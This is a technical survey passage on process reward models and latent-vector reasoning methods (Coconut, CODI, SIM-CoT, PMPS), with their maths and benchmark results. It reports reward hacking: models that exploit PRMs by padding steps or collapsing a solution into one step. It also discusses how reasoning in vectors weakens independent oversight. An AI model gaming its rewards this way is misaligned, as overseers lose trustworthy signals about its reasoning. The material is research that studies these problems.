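Here $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Training raises the scores of solutions with correct answers and lowers the others. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm splits into one term per token, and each term is an implicit process reward. Steps don't have to be marked, but the terms in a line can be added up to score that line.

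Suppose the reference model gives the token "45" a probability of 0.05 after "750 / 15 =", and training has reduced it to 0.01. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value the researchers used, writing "45" earns $0.05 \times \ln(0.2) \approx -0.080$. If training has raised the probability of "50" from 0.80 to 0.90, writing "50" earns about +0.006.

The running total of these rewards also has a meaning. Up to token $t$ it equals

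$$q_t=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid y_{\le t})}\!\left[e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution from that point. For large $\beta$, this approaches the ordinary average of the final scores, like a soft label. For small $\beta$, it approaches the best final score, like a hard label. Each token's reward is the change in this total, so it gives credit for progress without sampling any continuations (a form of reward shaping).

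The equation holds for any two language models, even if neither has learned any maths, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and averaging it over the reference model's continuations cancels everything after token $t$. The equation links each token to the model's own final score, and only training on outcomes can make that score follow correctness.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on MATH with three solution-writing models and 4, 16 or 64 candidates per problem. Their best version averaged 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for their reproduction of Math-Shepherd. Another version averaged 48.4%, and Math-Shepherd took about 38.8 times as much computation to develop as that version did. Results depended on the training objective, and one version reached only 45.7%. The reference model's token probabilities gave 45.8% without any reward training, so much of the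 ability to pick good solutions existed before that training. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the results, though the researchers warned that noise in the labels, or their way of using them, might be the reason.

Implicit rewards look much worse as a test of soundness. Zhang and colleagues tested two published models of this type, called EurusPRM, and both scored about 31 on ProcessBench. Among Omni-MATH solutions that reached the right answer despite a wrong step, the models found that step in about 20%, far more than the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data. But they also reported errors in at least three-quarters of the fully correct Omni-MATH solutions, so the higher rate probably didn't come from careful checking.

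PRIME, a method from EurusPRM's developers, uses implicit rewards during reinforcement learning and keeps updating the reward model from checks on the new answers. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out that PRIME works only when outcomes are simply right or wrong. The paper adapts the log-ratio to software agents by computing one reward for each whole action and learning from pairs of attempts at the same task, one of which turned out better. The agent's actions provide the step boundaries.

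### DeepSeek's reasons for not using a PRM

The Chinese company DeepSeek had taken part in Math-Shepherd and proposed a process-supervised version of GRPO in DeepSeekMath, but it trained its best-known reasoning model without a PRM. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes R1-Zero, which was trained by applying GRPO directly to a model that had only been pretrained. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program gave one reward for a correct answer, which for code meant passing tests, and another for putting the reasoning between designated markers. No reward depended on whether an intermediate step was right.

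During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. These results weaken the argument that hard problems need step labels because a model learns too little from outcomes. With enough samples and a reliable check on the answer, a large model learned a great deal from outcomes alone. The results don't show how often R1-Zero's correct answers came from sound reasoning.

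The paper lists PRMs among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons for abandoning them. The first is that a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning. R1-Zero reasoned in readable text, but such text doesn't necessarily divide into gradable steps. In one published example, the model squares both sides of an equation twice, writes "Wait, wait", and starts again from the original equation. A grader would have to decide whether the abandoned lines were mistakes or reasonable exploration. Under PRM800K's rule of stopping at the first error, the lines after a mistake would get no label, even if they corrected it.

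DeepSeek's second reason was that it is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels might not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale. The Qwen team's results support the concern about automatic labels when they come from rollouts, but also show that a judge can label steps considerably better.

The third reason was reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* claims that a model-based PRM "inevitably" leads to it, and that retraining the PRM to counter this takes more computing power and complicates the process. The same objection applies to implicit rewards, which avoid the problem of step boundaries but still come from a neural network. DeepSeek also declined to use neural outcome reward models for reasoning tasks, so its objection was to learned rewards in general.

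DeepSeek agreed that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but found the benefit small compared with the extra computation they require in large-scale reinforcement learning. It said its failures did not prove the approach unworkable.

### PRMs for longer reasoning

Three months later, *Stop Summation* (2025) documented the kind of reward hacking DeepSeek had described. Reinforcement learning commonly credits a step with the sum of the rewards that follow. When those rewards were PRM scores, a model learned to write many thinking steps and avoid the solution steps where it could be wrong. Another way of calculating the advantage penalised answers with more steps, and the model eventually put everything into a single step, leaving the PRM no steps to compare within the solution. A model that controls its own line breaks can therefore exploit the way researchers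 divide its work into steps, which makes DeepSeek's first problem worse.

The remedy in *Stop Summation* is to base a step's credit on the lowest future score instead of the sum of future scores, and to add rewards for verified answers. A run that used both but doubled the weight of the process rewards still collapsed at training step 365, with a sharp fall in rewards and accuracy. This supports DeepSeek's warning about reward hacking, though "inevitably" is too strong if a suitable balance of rewards can keep training stable.

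A PRM from September 2026 deals with the problem of abandoned and corrected lines. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, treat the reasoning after each step as either valid or containing an unresolved error. For step $t$, the PRM predicts a break probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, the chance that it fixes an earlier error. The probability $p_t$ that the reasoning is now valid is

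$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

If the reasoning is certainly valid before "750 / 15 = 45" and the PRM gives that line a break probability of 0.90, the probability of validity drops to 0.10. If the next line corrects the result to 50, with a repair probability of 0.90 and no chance of a new error, the probability rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.91. It could not rise this way if it were computed by multiplying separate step scores.

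The researchers trained this PRM on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger number of solutions with only outcome labels. The final probability of validity depends on every break and repair in the solution, so training on an outcome label also adjusts the predictions for earlier steps. With a 4B base model, the PRM outperformed the Qwen team's 7B PRM by an average of 5.6% in beam search, where the PRM decides which partial solutions to continue, and by 2.1% in reinforcement learning. These gains are useful but much smaller than R1-Zero's gains without a PRM.

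The method also brings back some of the weakness of rollout labels. PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so they contain no examples of a later step repairing one. The PRM must learn about repairs mainly from outcomes, and a solution that reaches the right answer by luck after an error could train it to treat a later step as a repair when it wasn't one. Gan and colleagues reduce this risk by using a language-model judge to filter out outcome data in which invalid reasoning leads to a correct answer.

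PRMs may be most useful where checking answers provides no signal, as when every answer in a GRPO group is wrong. Gan and colleagues describe VeriGate, which uses a PRM only for groups where the outcome rewards don't distinguish between answers. This limits how much a model can gain from fooling the PRM, while still letting it learn from problems it can't yet solve.

### Who reads the reasoning

Checking outcomes remains the usual way to train reasoning models on maths and code, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. For open-ended questions and creative writing, developers use learned reward models, written criteria or language-model judges, and must decide whether the grader should see the reasoning as well as the answer. Rewarding a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

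When DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, only some of the rewards depended on the written reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary in order to interfere less with the underlying reasoning. The reward model for safety scored the reasoning as well, to catch harmful content there. A third reward was based on the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language, because R1-Zero had tended to mix English and Chinese. This reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance.

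## Coconut: reward models for reasoning in vectors

DeepSeek could choose which parts of R1's reasoning to reward because all of it was text. In December 2024, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta and UC San Diego published *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, which described a way of training a language model to reason without text. They called it Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". They argued that most words in a written solution only make it read fluently, yet a model uses almost as much computation on each of these words as on each of the few that require planning.

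### Feeding the hidden state back

A Coconut model has two modes. In language mode it chooses a token as usual and takes that token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token as an input) as its next input. In latent mode it takes the last hidden state itself instead. If latent mode runs from position $i$ to position $j$, the sequence of inputs is

$$[\,e(x_1),\dots,e(x_i),\;h_i,\;h_{i+1},\dots,h_{j-1},\;e(x_j),\dots]$$

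where $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$ and $h_i$ is the last hidden state at position $i$. The tokens $x_i$ and $x_j$ are markers that open and close latent mode. Hao and colleagues tried letting the model decide when to stop, but a fixed number of vectors worked about as well, so they used that.

The Coconut experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, in which each latent thought is a list of 768 numbers. Because the model doesn't pick a word between one thought and the next, training can trace an error in the answer back through every vector and adjust the computation that produced each one. However, the model must compute the vectors one after another, which slows training.

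### Removing the written steps in stages

Training starts with complete written solutions. At stage $k$, the researchers replace the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ vectors. For GSM8K, they set $c$ to 2 and ran three such stages, then a final stage that deleted any remaining written steps without adding more vectors.

In the tree problem, the first stage would replace the line about planks with two vectors, and the model would still write out the tables, revenue and profit. By the third stage, six vectors would replace the lines about planks, tables and revenue. The last stage would delete the profit line too, so the model would give the answer, $12,000, right after the six vectors.

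The training loss covers only the text after the vectors. Hao and colleagues point out that this doesn't train the vectors to compress the lines they replaced, only to help predict what follows. The first two vectors might encode 750 planks, or something else that makes the later lines easier to predict. Early in training, the remaining written steps provide some feedback about the process. By the last stage, only the answer is left, so training is outcome-based.

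Hao and colleagues compared Coconut with ordinary chain of thought, with a model trained to answer directly, and with versions of Coconut that lacked one of its parts. One version kept the curriculum but filled the latent positions with a learned "pause" token, which gives the model extra positions to compute in but feeds no hidden state back. They also created ProsQA, a test that gives the model interconnected statements placing some made-up categories inside others, then asks which category something belongs to.

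| Training method | GSM8K accuracy | ProsQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Direct answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the staged curriculum | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Curriculum with pause tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Curriculum with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |

On GSM8K, Coconut was twice as accurate as direct answering but much less accurate than written reasoning, which took about three times as many tokens. Without the curriculum, Coconut did no better than direct answering, so the model needed written solutions to learn to reason in vectors.

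### Several alternatives in one vector

Hao and colleagues claim that one vector can hold several alternative next steps. To see what these latent thoughts contained, they switched the model from vectors to words early and recorded the probability it gave each category. In one ProsQA problem about "Alex", the model gave its highest probability after one thought, 0.33, to a category called lempus. After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to rorpus, which is reachable through a different category, grimpus. A written chain that took the most likely option at each step would have started with lempus. The researchers concluded that Coconut does something like a breadth-first search, which examines all the options at one level before going deeper.

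A spread of probability over several possible next words after a latent thought doesn't show that the thought contains a search, because any language model produces such a spread before choosing a word. In Coconut's own experiments, replacing the vectors with pause tokens lowered ProsQA accuracy by only 0.4 points, which also weakens the case for search. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* uses the same pause-token control, because the reserved positions and the curriculum might produce search-like patterns even when the model doesn't feed its hidden states back in.

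In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) ended latent mode early in Coconut models they had trained and found that the answers to ProsQA problems almost never changed, even with no vectors. They also trained models that could answer directly, after written reasoning, or after reasoning in vectors, using the same training data for all three modes. On ProsQA, Coconut's vectors gave these models no advantage over answering directly. As Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge, the models may still search while they process the question, but they don't need the latent thoughts to do it.

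GSM8K is a better benchmark for trying to grade the vectors. Feeding the hidden states back scored ten points higher there than using pause tokens, so the vectors seem to contribute something a grader could assess.

### A PRM and an ORM for latent thoughts

In *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (October 2025), Wang, Vu and colleagues at Monash University trained GPT-2 with Coconut's original GSM8K settings, including six vectors per problem. They then built reward models for best-of-N selection.

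Wang and colleagues first had to get the model to produce different solutions. A text model does this by drawing its tokens at random, but Coconut computes the same six vectors every time. They therefore used dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, while the model produced its thoughts but not while it wrote its answer. Dropout made the model slightly less accurate, and a single sample was right 31.08% of the time.

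To label the thoughts, the researchers treated each vector as a step and applied Math-Shepherd's rollout method. They sampled five paths for each training problem, kept one path for each distinct answer, and ran ten continuations from every vector to give it a hard label and a soft label. The PRM learned to predict both. After they balanced positives and negatives, the PRM had 238,000 training examples and the ORM 324,000.

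| Samples per problem | Ceiling | Majority vote | PRM (hard labels) | PRM (soft labels) | ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.08% | 31.08% | 31.08% | 31.08% | 31.08% |
| 4 | 38.67% | 31.61% | 32.45% | 32.37% | 32.15% |
| 16 | 42.61% | 32.15% | 33.36% | 32.37% | 32.37% |
| 32 | 44.43% | 32.15% | 32.83% | 33.28% | 31.39% |

A perfect selector would pick a correct sample whenever there was one, so its accuracy is the upper limit for choosing among samples. On the 1,319 test problems, a single sample solves 410, the best PRM solves 440 by choosing among 16 samples, and a perfect selector would solve 562. The PRM thus achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement, and it solved only 16 more problems than majority voting. Its accuracy of 33.36% is also slightly below the 34.1% that Hao and colleagues reported for a single pass without dropout, so some of the gain may only make up for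 accuracy lost to dropout.

The choice should not have been very hard, since 16 samples contained only 2.6 different answers on average. The best PRM result used only the last vector's score. Zhang and colleagues had found that this rule worked best for rollout-trained PRMs on text, and it makes a PRM behave much like an ORM. Using the minimum, maximum or mean score instead gave between 32.4% and 33.1% at 16 samples.

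Wang and colleagues also checked the PRM's judgments of individual thoughts, using test problems and 20 continuations per vector. Only 28.2% of the vectors had a positive hard label. The PRM accepted 77.3% of these positive vectors, but its precision, the share of accepted vectors with a positive label, was only 41.6%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of those two figures, was 54.1%. A grader that accepted every vector would have a precision of 28.2% and an F1 of 44.0%, so the PRM had learned something, though not much. It was likely to accept too many vectors because half of its training examples were positive. The ORM did no better, with a precision of 39.1%.

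### Comparing correct and incorrect thoughts

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the vectors. They measured how evenly the thoughts vary across their dimensions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Thoughts with positive labels scored 0.0134 and the others 0.0130, so both groups occupy the same narrow part of the available space. They also measured how far each vector concentrates its weight in a few of its numbers, and the two groups scored 0.21 and 0.22. Plotted in two dimensions, the thoughts formed two clear clusters, one for the first vector of each pair and one for the second, with correct and incorrect thoughts mixed together in both.

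They then treated the six vectors as a path and measured its spread, bending, the similarity of neighbouring thoughts and how directly it ran from start to finish. Across all the paths, only the spread differed significantly between correct and incorrect reasoning, by 0.17 standard deviations. Among paths where the PRM had judged every step correctly, the spread differed by 1.14 standard deviations and the similarity of neighbouring thoughts by 0.97. These differences are large, but the researchers had selected those paths because the PRM succeeded on them, and the significance tests were borderline for a study that made twelve comparisons.

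These measurements could miss information that a grader needs, because whether a thought is correct depends on the problem. A vector that encodes 750 would be right in the tree problem and wrong in a problem where the correct figure is 705, so pooling thoughts from many problems would put the same vector in both the correct and the incorrect group. The PRM's poor results are better evidence, because a reward model built on Coconut can take the question into account.

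Wang and colleagues blame Coconut's training, which puts no loss on the thoughts and so doesn't train the model to keep good and bad ones apart. They suggest training that encourages more varied vectors or contrasts correct and incorrect reasoning. Other researchers have since added more structure to latent thoughts. The problem may also be specific to Coconut, since a study of Huginn, which reasons in hidden states in a different way, found that correct and incorrect reasoning were easier to tell apart.

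### Replacing the thoughts with noise

A grader's verdict on a thought matters only if the thought affects the answer. To test this, Wang and colleagues mixed each thought $s$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion $\rho$:

$$s' = (1-\rho)\,s + \rho\,\epsilon$$

The model had five attempts at each problem, and Pass@5 is the share of problems for which at least one attempt was right. Pass@5 was 39.20% without noise, 38.67% with 20% noise, and 34.80% with 40% noise. It then dropped to 20.32% with 60% noise and to 12.59% when noise replaced the thoughts entirely.

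The model therefore lost about two-thirds of its successes without its thoughts. Wang and colleagues stress the remaining third, which they say raises questions about what the thoughts contribute. But GPT-2 can answer some of these problems without reasoning. Hao and colleagues' direct-answer model got 16.5% right in one attempt, and You, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models*, found that such a model solved 22.3% when given four attempts. Compared with these figures, 12.59% is low. Coconut most likely does use its vectors on GSM8K, except on problems easy enough to answer without them.

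However, the noise test doesn't show what the vectors are used for. Random numbers are unlike anything in the model's training, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost reasoning. The model could also depend on the vectors without using them to work through the problem step by step. If each vector did a further piece of work, more vectors should help with longer problems. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports a separate Coconut run on grade-school maths in which accuracy was 32.65% with six vectors and with 21.

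Swapping in the vectors from another problem avoids the trouble with unfamiliar inputs. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* ran this test on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each using five latent thoughts, with multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4% when it received the written reasoning from a different question, but barely changed, from 60.9% to 61.0%, when it received another question's vectors. The other three models showed the same contrast. However, the researchers had trained these models to reason on logic puzzles, so the models may never have learned to use their vectors for exam questions.

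Whether a model relies on its latent thoughts seems to depend on the task and the training. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that a standard Coconut model got 97.8% on ProsQA with or without noise in its thoughts. A PRM for that model would grade vectors that don't affect its accuracy. The researchers then reused data from earlier stages of the curriculum in later ones and, in the early stages, trained the model to predict only the next step after the vectors instead of all the remaining text. With both changes, accuracy was 93.6% without noise and 4.4% with it. Either change alone left the model almost unaffected by noise.

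### A small model and one dataset

The Monash result comes from a very small model, one dataset and one way of producing varied samples. Wang and colleagues compare their gains with the larger ones that other researchers got from text PRMs, but those researchers used much bigger models. A reward model the size of GPT-2 might do badly on written solutions too, and Wang and colleagues did not train one to check. Their study therefore can't show whether their gains were smaller because vectors are hard to grade or because the reward model was weak.

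A second attempt on the same kind of model suggests that better labels help only a little. You et al. ran 128 continuations from each thought instead of ten, and trained their reward model to compare eight candidate thoughts at the same position instead of scoring each one separately. When the reward model chose among eight samples, accuracy on GSM8K was 35.4%, compared with 33.6% for majority voting and 34.0% for a single pass without dropout. With four samples, accuracy was 34.5%, while a perfect selector would have reached 46.7%.

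That ceiling is well above the 38.67% that Wang et al. found with four samples, so the sampling method also matters. You et al. had tuned the dropout rate to solve as many problems as possible. *GTS* (2026) trains a small module to decide how to vary each thought, which gave consistently better results than dropout.

Coconut itself may not scale well. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained it on GPT-2, it beat direct answering on a version of GSM8K by about 16 points. On Llama-3.2-1B, which is about ten times the size, Coconut scored 35.7%, compared with 30.1% for direct answers and 59.4% for written reasoning. Another group had reported 45.3% for Coconut on that model, still far below written reasoning. A developer who wanted accuracy from these models would have chosen written reasoning, which people can read.

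### No independent grader

Wang and colleagues had to build both reward models from the same Coconut model whose thoughts they were grading. Any person or model that reads the language can grade a written solution. People graded the solutions of OpenAI's generator, and Math-Shepherd's PRM chose among the solutions of a model ten times the size of the one that produced its labels. A latent thought has meaning only within the network that produced it. A network with hidden states of a different length can't take the vector as input, and a separately trained network with hidden states of the same length would probably use the 768 numbers differently.

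This is a serious loss for a supervisor who wants an independent check, because a grader that starts as a copy of the generator is likely to miss the generator's errors. If the generator tends to confuse 750 with 705, the grader may miss the mistake. The supervisor can't have a stronger model or a person check the reasoning instead. If the supervisor retrains the generator, the grader would probably need retraining too, because the vectors' meanings may have changed. The labels also depend on the generator, which produced the ten continuations from each thought. The only information that didn't come from the generator was the correct answer to each problem.

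Translating the vectors into text could make it possible to use an outside grader again. Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this by computing which tokens each thought would have produced if the model had been in language mode. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The most likely tokens for successive thoughts included 30, 40 and 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer.

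They also developed a method that works without a reference solution. It proposes a step that a vector might encode, such as 10 × 3 = 30, then changes the 10 in the question and checks whether the number in the vector changes to match. On problems that the GPT-2 Coconut model answered correctly, the method recovered a complete chain of steps 67% of the time when every step had to pass three such checks, and 93% of the time when each had to pass only one. An independent PRM or a person could grade these chains.

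The translation works worst when the model's answer is wrong, which is when a supervisor most needs it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered a chain up to 62 percentage points less often in those cases. A missing chain could serve as a warning, but it wouldn't show where the error was. The method also recovered chains less often from Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B, by up to 49 percentage points. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the model uses the recovered steps to reach its answer. They suspect that the thoughts are readable because the models learned from written solutions, and that the method may fail on models that learn latent reasoning without them.

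## Written solutions as targets for latent steps

Coconut's training deletes the written steps one by one, until only the answer shapes what the vectors contain. Three later methods, CODI, SIM-CoT and PMPS, use the written solution as a target throughout training and drop it when the model runs. The main experiments for all three use GSM8K-Aug, a version of GSM8K's training set that GPT-4 expanded to about 385,000 problems. Its solutions contain only arithmetic, so the tree problem would appear as 30×25=750, 750/15=50, 50×300=15000 and 15000−3000=12000.

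### CODI: one target before the answer

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train a single language model on two tasks at once. As the teacher, the model learns to write out the reasoning and then the answer. As the student, it produces six latent thoughts by feeding its hidden states back, much as Coconut does, and then learns to give the answer. A third loss connects the two tasks at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:", where it pulls the student's hidden state towards the teacher's in each of the model's $M$ layers:

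$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\left|\,\mathrm{sg}[h^{\,l}_{\text{teacher}}]-h^{\,l}_{\text{student}}\right|$$

The symbol sg stops the gradient, so this loss treats the teacher's state as fixed and changes only the student's. The teacher has processed the written steps by the time it reaches the colon, but the student has to reach a similar state with only the question and its six vectors.

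The researchers leave the last written step out of the training data because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it. In the tree problem, the teacher would see 750, 50 and 15,000 but still have to subtract the labour cost. Keeping the last step lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%, and removing the loss at the colon lowered it to 24.5%. The full method nearly matched the 44.1% that GPT-2 reached with written reasoning. The gap was larger on Llama-3.2-1B, where the method reached 55.6% and written reasoning reached 61.6%.

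CODI sets no target for any individual thought vector. The state at the colon depends on the whole written solution, and the six vectors can produce a similar state in any way. The first vector's training signal also comes from six or more positions away, which Shen and colleagues expect to become a bigger problem with longer reasoning.

### SIM-CoT: one vector for each written step

SIM-CoT can be added to either Coconut or CODI. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, use a second network during training, called a decoder, which has the same architecture as the main model. The decoder receives the latent thought $z_k$ and has to write step $k$ from it, without seeing the question. If $y_{k,t}$ is token $t$ of that step, the loss is

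$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}=-\sum_{k}\sum_{t}\log p_\phi(y_{k,t}\mid z_k,\,y_{k,<t})$$

In the tree problem, the decoder would have to write "30×25=750" from the first vector alone. If the vector lacks the information to do this, the decoder does badly, and the error passes back through the decoder to the model that produced the vector. The researchers remove the decoder after training, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

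With Llama-3.2-1B as the main model and CODI as the base method, a 1B decoder raised accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1%, but 3B and 8B decoders lowered it to 50.4% and 50.0%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the larger decoders represent information differently from the model whose vectors they read. An outside grader of Coconut's thoughts would face the same difficulty.

### Two kinds of collapse

Wei and colleagues developed SIM-CoT after finding that Coconut's training sometimes failed when they increased the number of latent steps. In a failed run with five latent steps, accuracy fell to 12.5%. The average distance between the latent vectors was 4.2, compared with 28.3 in a successful run, and they decoded mostly to numbers, with hardly any operators such as plus and minus. This is representation collapse, in which vectors that should hold different information become nearly the same.

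In September 2026, Li and colleagues described two milder patterns in GPT-2 and proposed Prototype-Mediated Process Supervision (PMPS) to prevent them. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, on 100 test problems. In the CODI model, the average similarity was 0.69 among odd-numbered thoughts and 0.80 among even-numbered ones, but 0.25 between the two groups, a pattern they call odd-even collapse. In the SIM-CoT model they found tail collapse, with an average similarity of 0.81 among the last three thoughts and 0.59 among the first three. They attribute tail collapse to SIM-CoT's one-to-one rule, which leaves the last vectors without a target because 99% of the training solutions have fewer than six steps.

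Neither pattern is necessarily a fault. Shen and colleagues had also noticed that CODI's thoughts alternate, and suggested that the vectors between results might be transitional states in a calculation. A three-step problem also may not need six different thoughts. PMPS has neither pattern and is more accurate, but that doesn't show that the patterns caused the other models' errors.

### PMPS: matching through prototypes

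PMPS starts from CODI's teacher and student and adds a target for the latent thoughts themselves. The target is the teacher's hidden states at every token of the written reasoning. Because there are many more of these states than latent thoughts, PMPS compares the two sets through learned reference vectors called prototypes. The GPT-2 version has six latent thoughts and 24 prototypes.

A small network projects each thought and each token's hidden state into the same space as the prototypes, and a score measures how close each is to every prototype. A balancing procedure then turns the scores into shares that add up to about 1 for each thought or token and give all prototypes roughly equal use. This discourages the thoughts from gathering around the same few prototypes.

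Thoughts and tokens match if their shares are similar. Suppose there are two prototypes, and the token "750" has shares of 0.9 and 0.1. One thought has shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and another has 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the token's shares by each thought's and adding the products gives an overlap of 0.74 with the first thought and 0.18 with the second. PMPS divides these overlaps by 0.3 and applies a softmax to get weights of about 0.87 and 0.13. Each token can match several thoughts, and each thought can match several tokens, so nobody has to mark where a step begins.

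The main loss uses the matched thoughts to predict each token's shares. For token $j$ and prototype $k$, the prediction is

$$\hat{q}_{jk}=\sum_{i} w_{ji}\,p_{ik}$$

where $w_{ji}$ is the token's matching weight for thought $i$, and $p_{ik}$ is the share that thought $i$ predicts for the prototype. If $q_{jk}$ is the token's own share and the written reasoning has $N$ tokens, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j,k} q_{jk}\,\log \hat{q}_{jk}$$ If the two thoughts predict the same shares as before, together they give the first prototype about 0.71. The token's share is 0.9, so training moves the thoughts towards that prototype. A second loss works in the other direction and predicts each thought's shares from the matched tokens.

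PMPS also favours matches between early thoughts and early tokens. It measures positions from 0 to 1 and subtracts $\alpha(u_j-v_i)^2$ from the matching score of a token at $u_j$ and a thought at $v_i$. For GPT-2, $\alpha$ starts at 2 and fades to 0 during training. Before normalisation, the penalty multiplies the weight between the first token and the last thought by about 0.14 at the start and 0.37 halfway through. By the end, only similarity affects the match.

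### Accuracy

Li and colleagues ran all four methods themselves and report these accuracies on GSM8K-Aug:

| Model | Written reasoning | CODI | SIM-CoT | PMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.50% | 40.86% | 42.08% | 44.35% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 59.82% | 39.35% | 42.08% | 46.70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.00% | 53.90% | 56.03% | 56.56% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 71.27% | 54.28% | 61.41% | 63.46% |

PMPS beats written reasoning only on GPT-2, the weakest model, by about 24 of 1,319 test problems. On the other three models, written reasoning is ahead by 6 to 13 points. On the harder MATH problems, Llama-3.2-3B scored 21.0% with written reasoning and 11.0% with PMPS, and Qwen3-4B scored 38.6% and 19.6%. PMPS used about an eighth as many tokens on MATH, so it is faster but less accurate. It has a practical advantage over SIM-CoT on MATH because the solutions aren't divided into steps that SIM-CoT could assign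 to vectors.

PMPS's lead over other latent methods is less certain than the table suggests, because CODI's results vary with who trains it. On GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% for Shen and colleagues, 42.0% for Wei and colleagues, and 40.86% for Li and colleagues. Wei and colleagues reported that SIM-CoT beat CODI by 3.4 points on Llama-3.2-1B, but when Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested the released models in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, CODI scored 55.5% and SIM-CoT 56.1%. Li and colleagues also compared PMPS only with the CODI-based version of SIM-CoT. Wei and colleagues had reported 44.8% on GPT-2 for the Coconut-based version, slightly above PMPS, and 36.6% for Coconut alone.

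One of PMPS's ablations also suggests a smaller benefit from process supervision. The researchers removed the main loss and kept the one that predicts thoughts from tokens. By their description, the remaining loss sends no gradient to the language model and can change only the prototypes and the projection network, which are discarded after training. GPT-2 therefore received no process supervision of its thoughts in this run, yet it scored 42.23%. Full PMPS scores 2.1 points higher than this run, compared with 3.5 points higher than the CODI baseline.

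### Imitating a solution

All three methods train a model to imitate a correct solution, and none grades the model's own steps. Suppose a model facing the tree problem works out that each tree brings in $500 and multiplies by 30 to get $15,000. A judge would accept this, but SIM-CoT's decoder would still have to write "30×25=750" from the first vector, so training would push the model away from a sound method. CODI constrains the choice of method less because it compares only the state before the answer.

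Uesato and colleagues counted imitation of human solutions as process-based feedback, and in their experiment it accounted for much of the drop in trace error. But their model wrote its solutions as text, which annotators could check for mistakes. A CODI or PMPS model produces vectors instead, and its training doesn't give a supervisor a score for the vectors it produces on a new problem. People may approve every step in the written solution, but their approval doesn't cover what the model computes in its place.

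SIM-CoT's decoder turns a latent thought into text, so it could help if developers kept it. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) trains the model itself to write out its reasoning from its latent thoughts alone, without the question or image. A person could grade that text, but would still need to know whether the answer depended on the thoughts the text describes.

These methods also require existing written solutions. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes most latent-reasoning training, including CODI's, as imitation of language labels. GPT-4 could supply hundreds of thousands of solutions to school problems, but a problem that neither people nor models can solve in writing has no written solution to imitate. Outcome-based training needs only a way to check the answer.

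### Whether the vectors carry out the steps

A model could learn vectors that resemble the written steps and still get its answer some other way. There is good evidence that the vectors contain information about the steps. Shen and colleagues decoded CODI's latent vectors on problems it had answered correctly and looked for the reference solution's intermediate results among the five most likely tokens. They found a match 97.1% of the time when the solution had one intermediate result and 75.0% of the time when it had three. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* reports that a linear map can reconstruct written steps from latent vectors, and that shifting the vectors along directions found with linear probes can improve performance.

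Li and colleagues decoded PMPS's thoughts in a few examples. In one, Janet pays $500 for materials and $800 to a jeweller, then 10% of the total for insurance. PMPS's second and fourth thoughts decoded to 1300 and 130, and it gave the correct answer, 1430. CODI and SIM-CoT both answered 1330. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such readings do not establish what caused the answer, and they report no experiment that altered PMPS's vectors.

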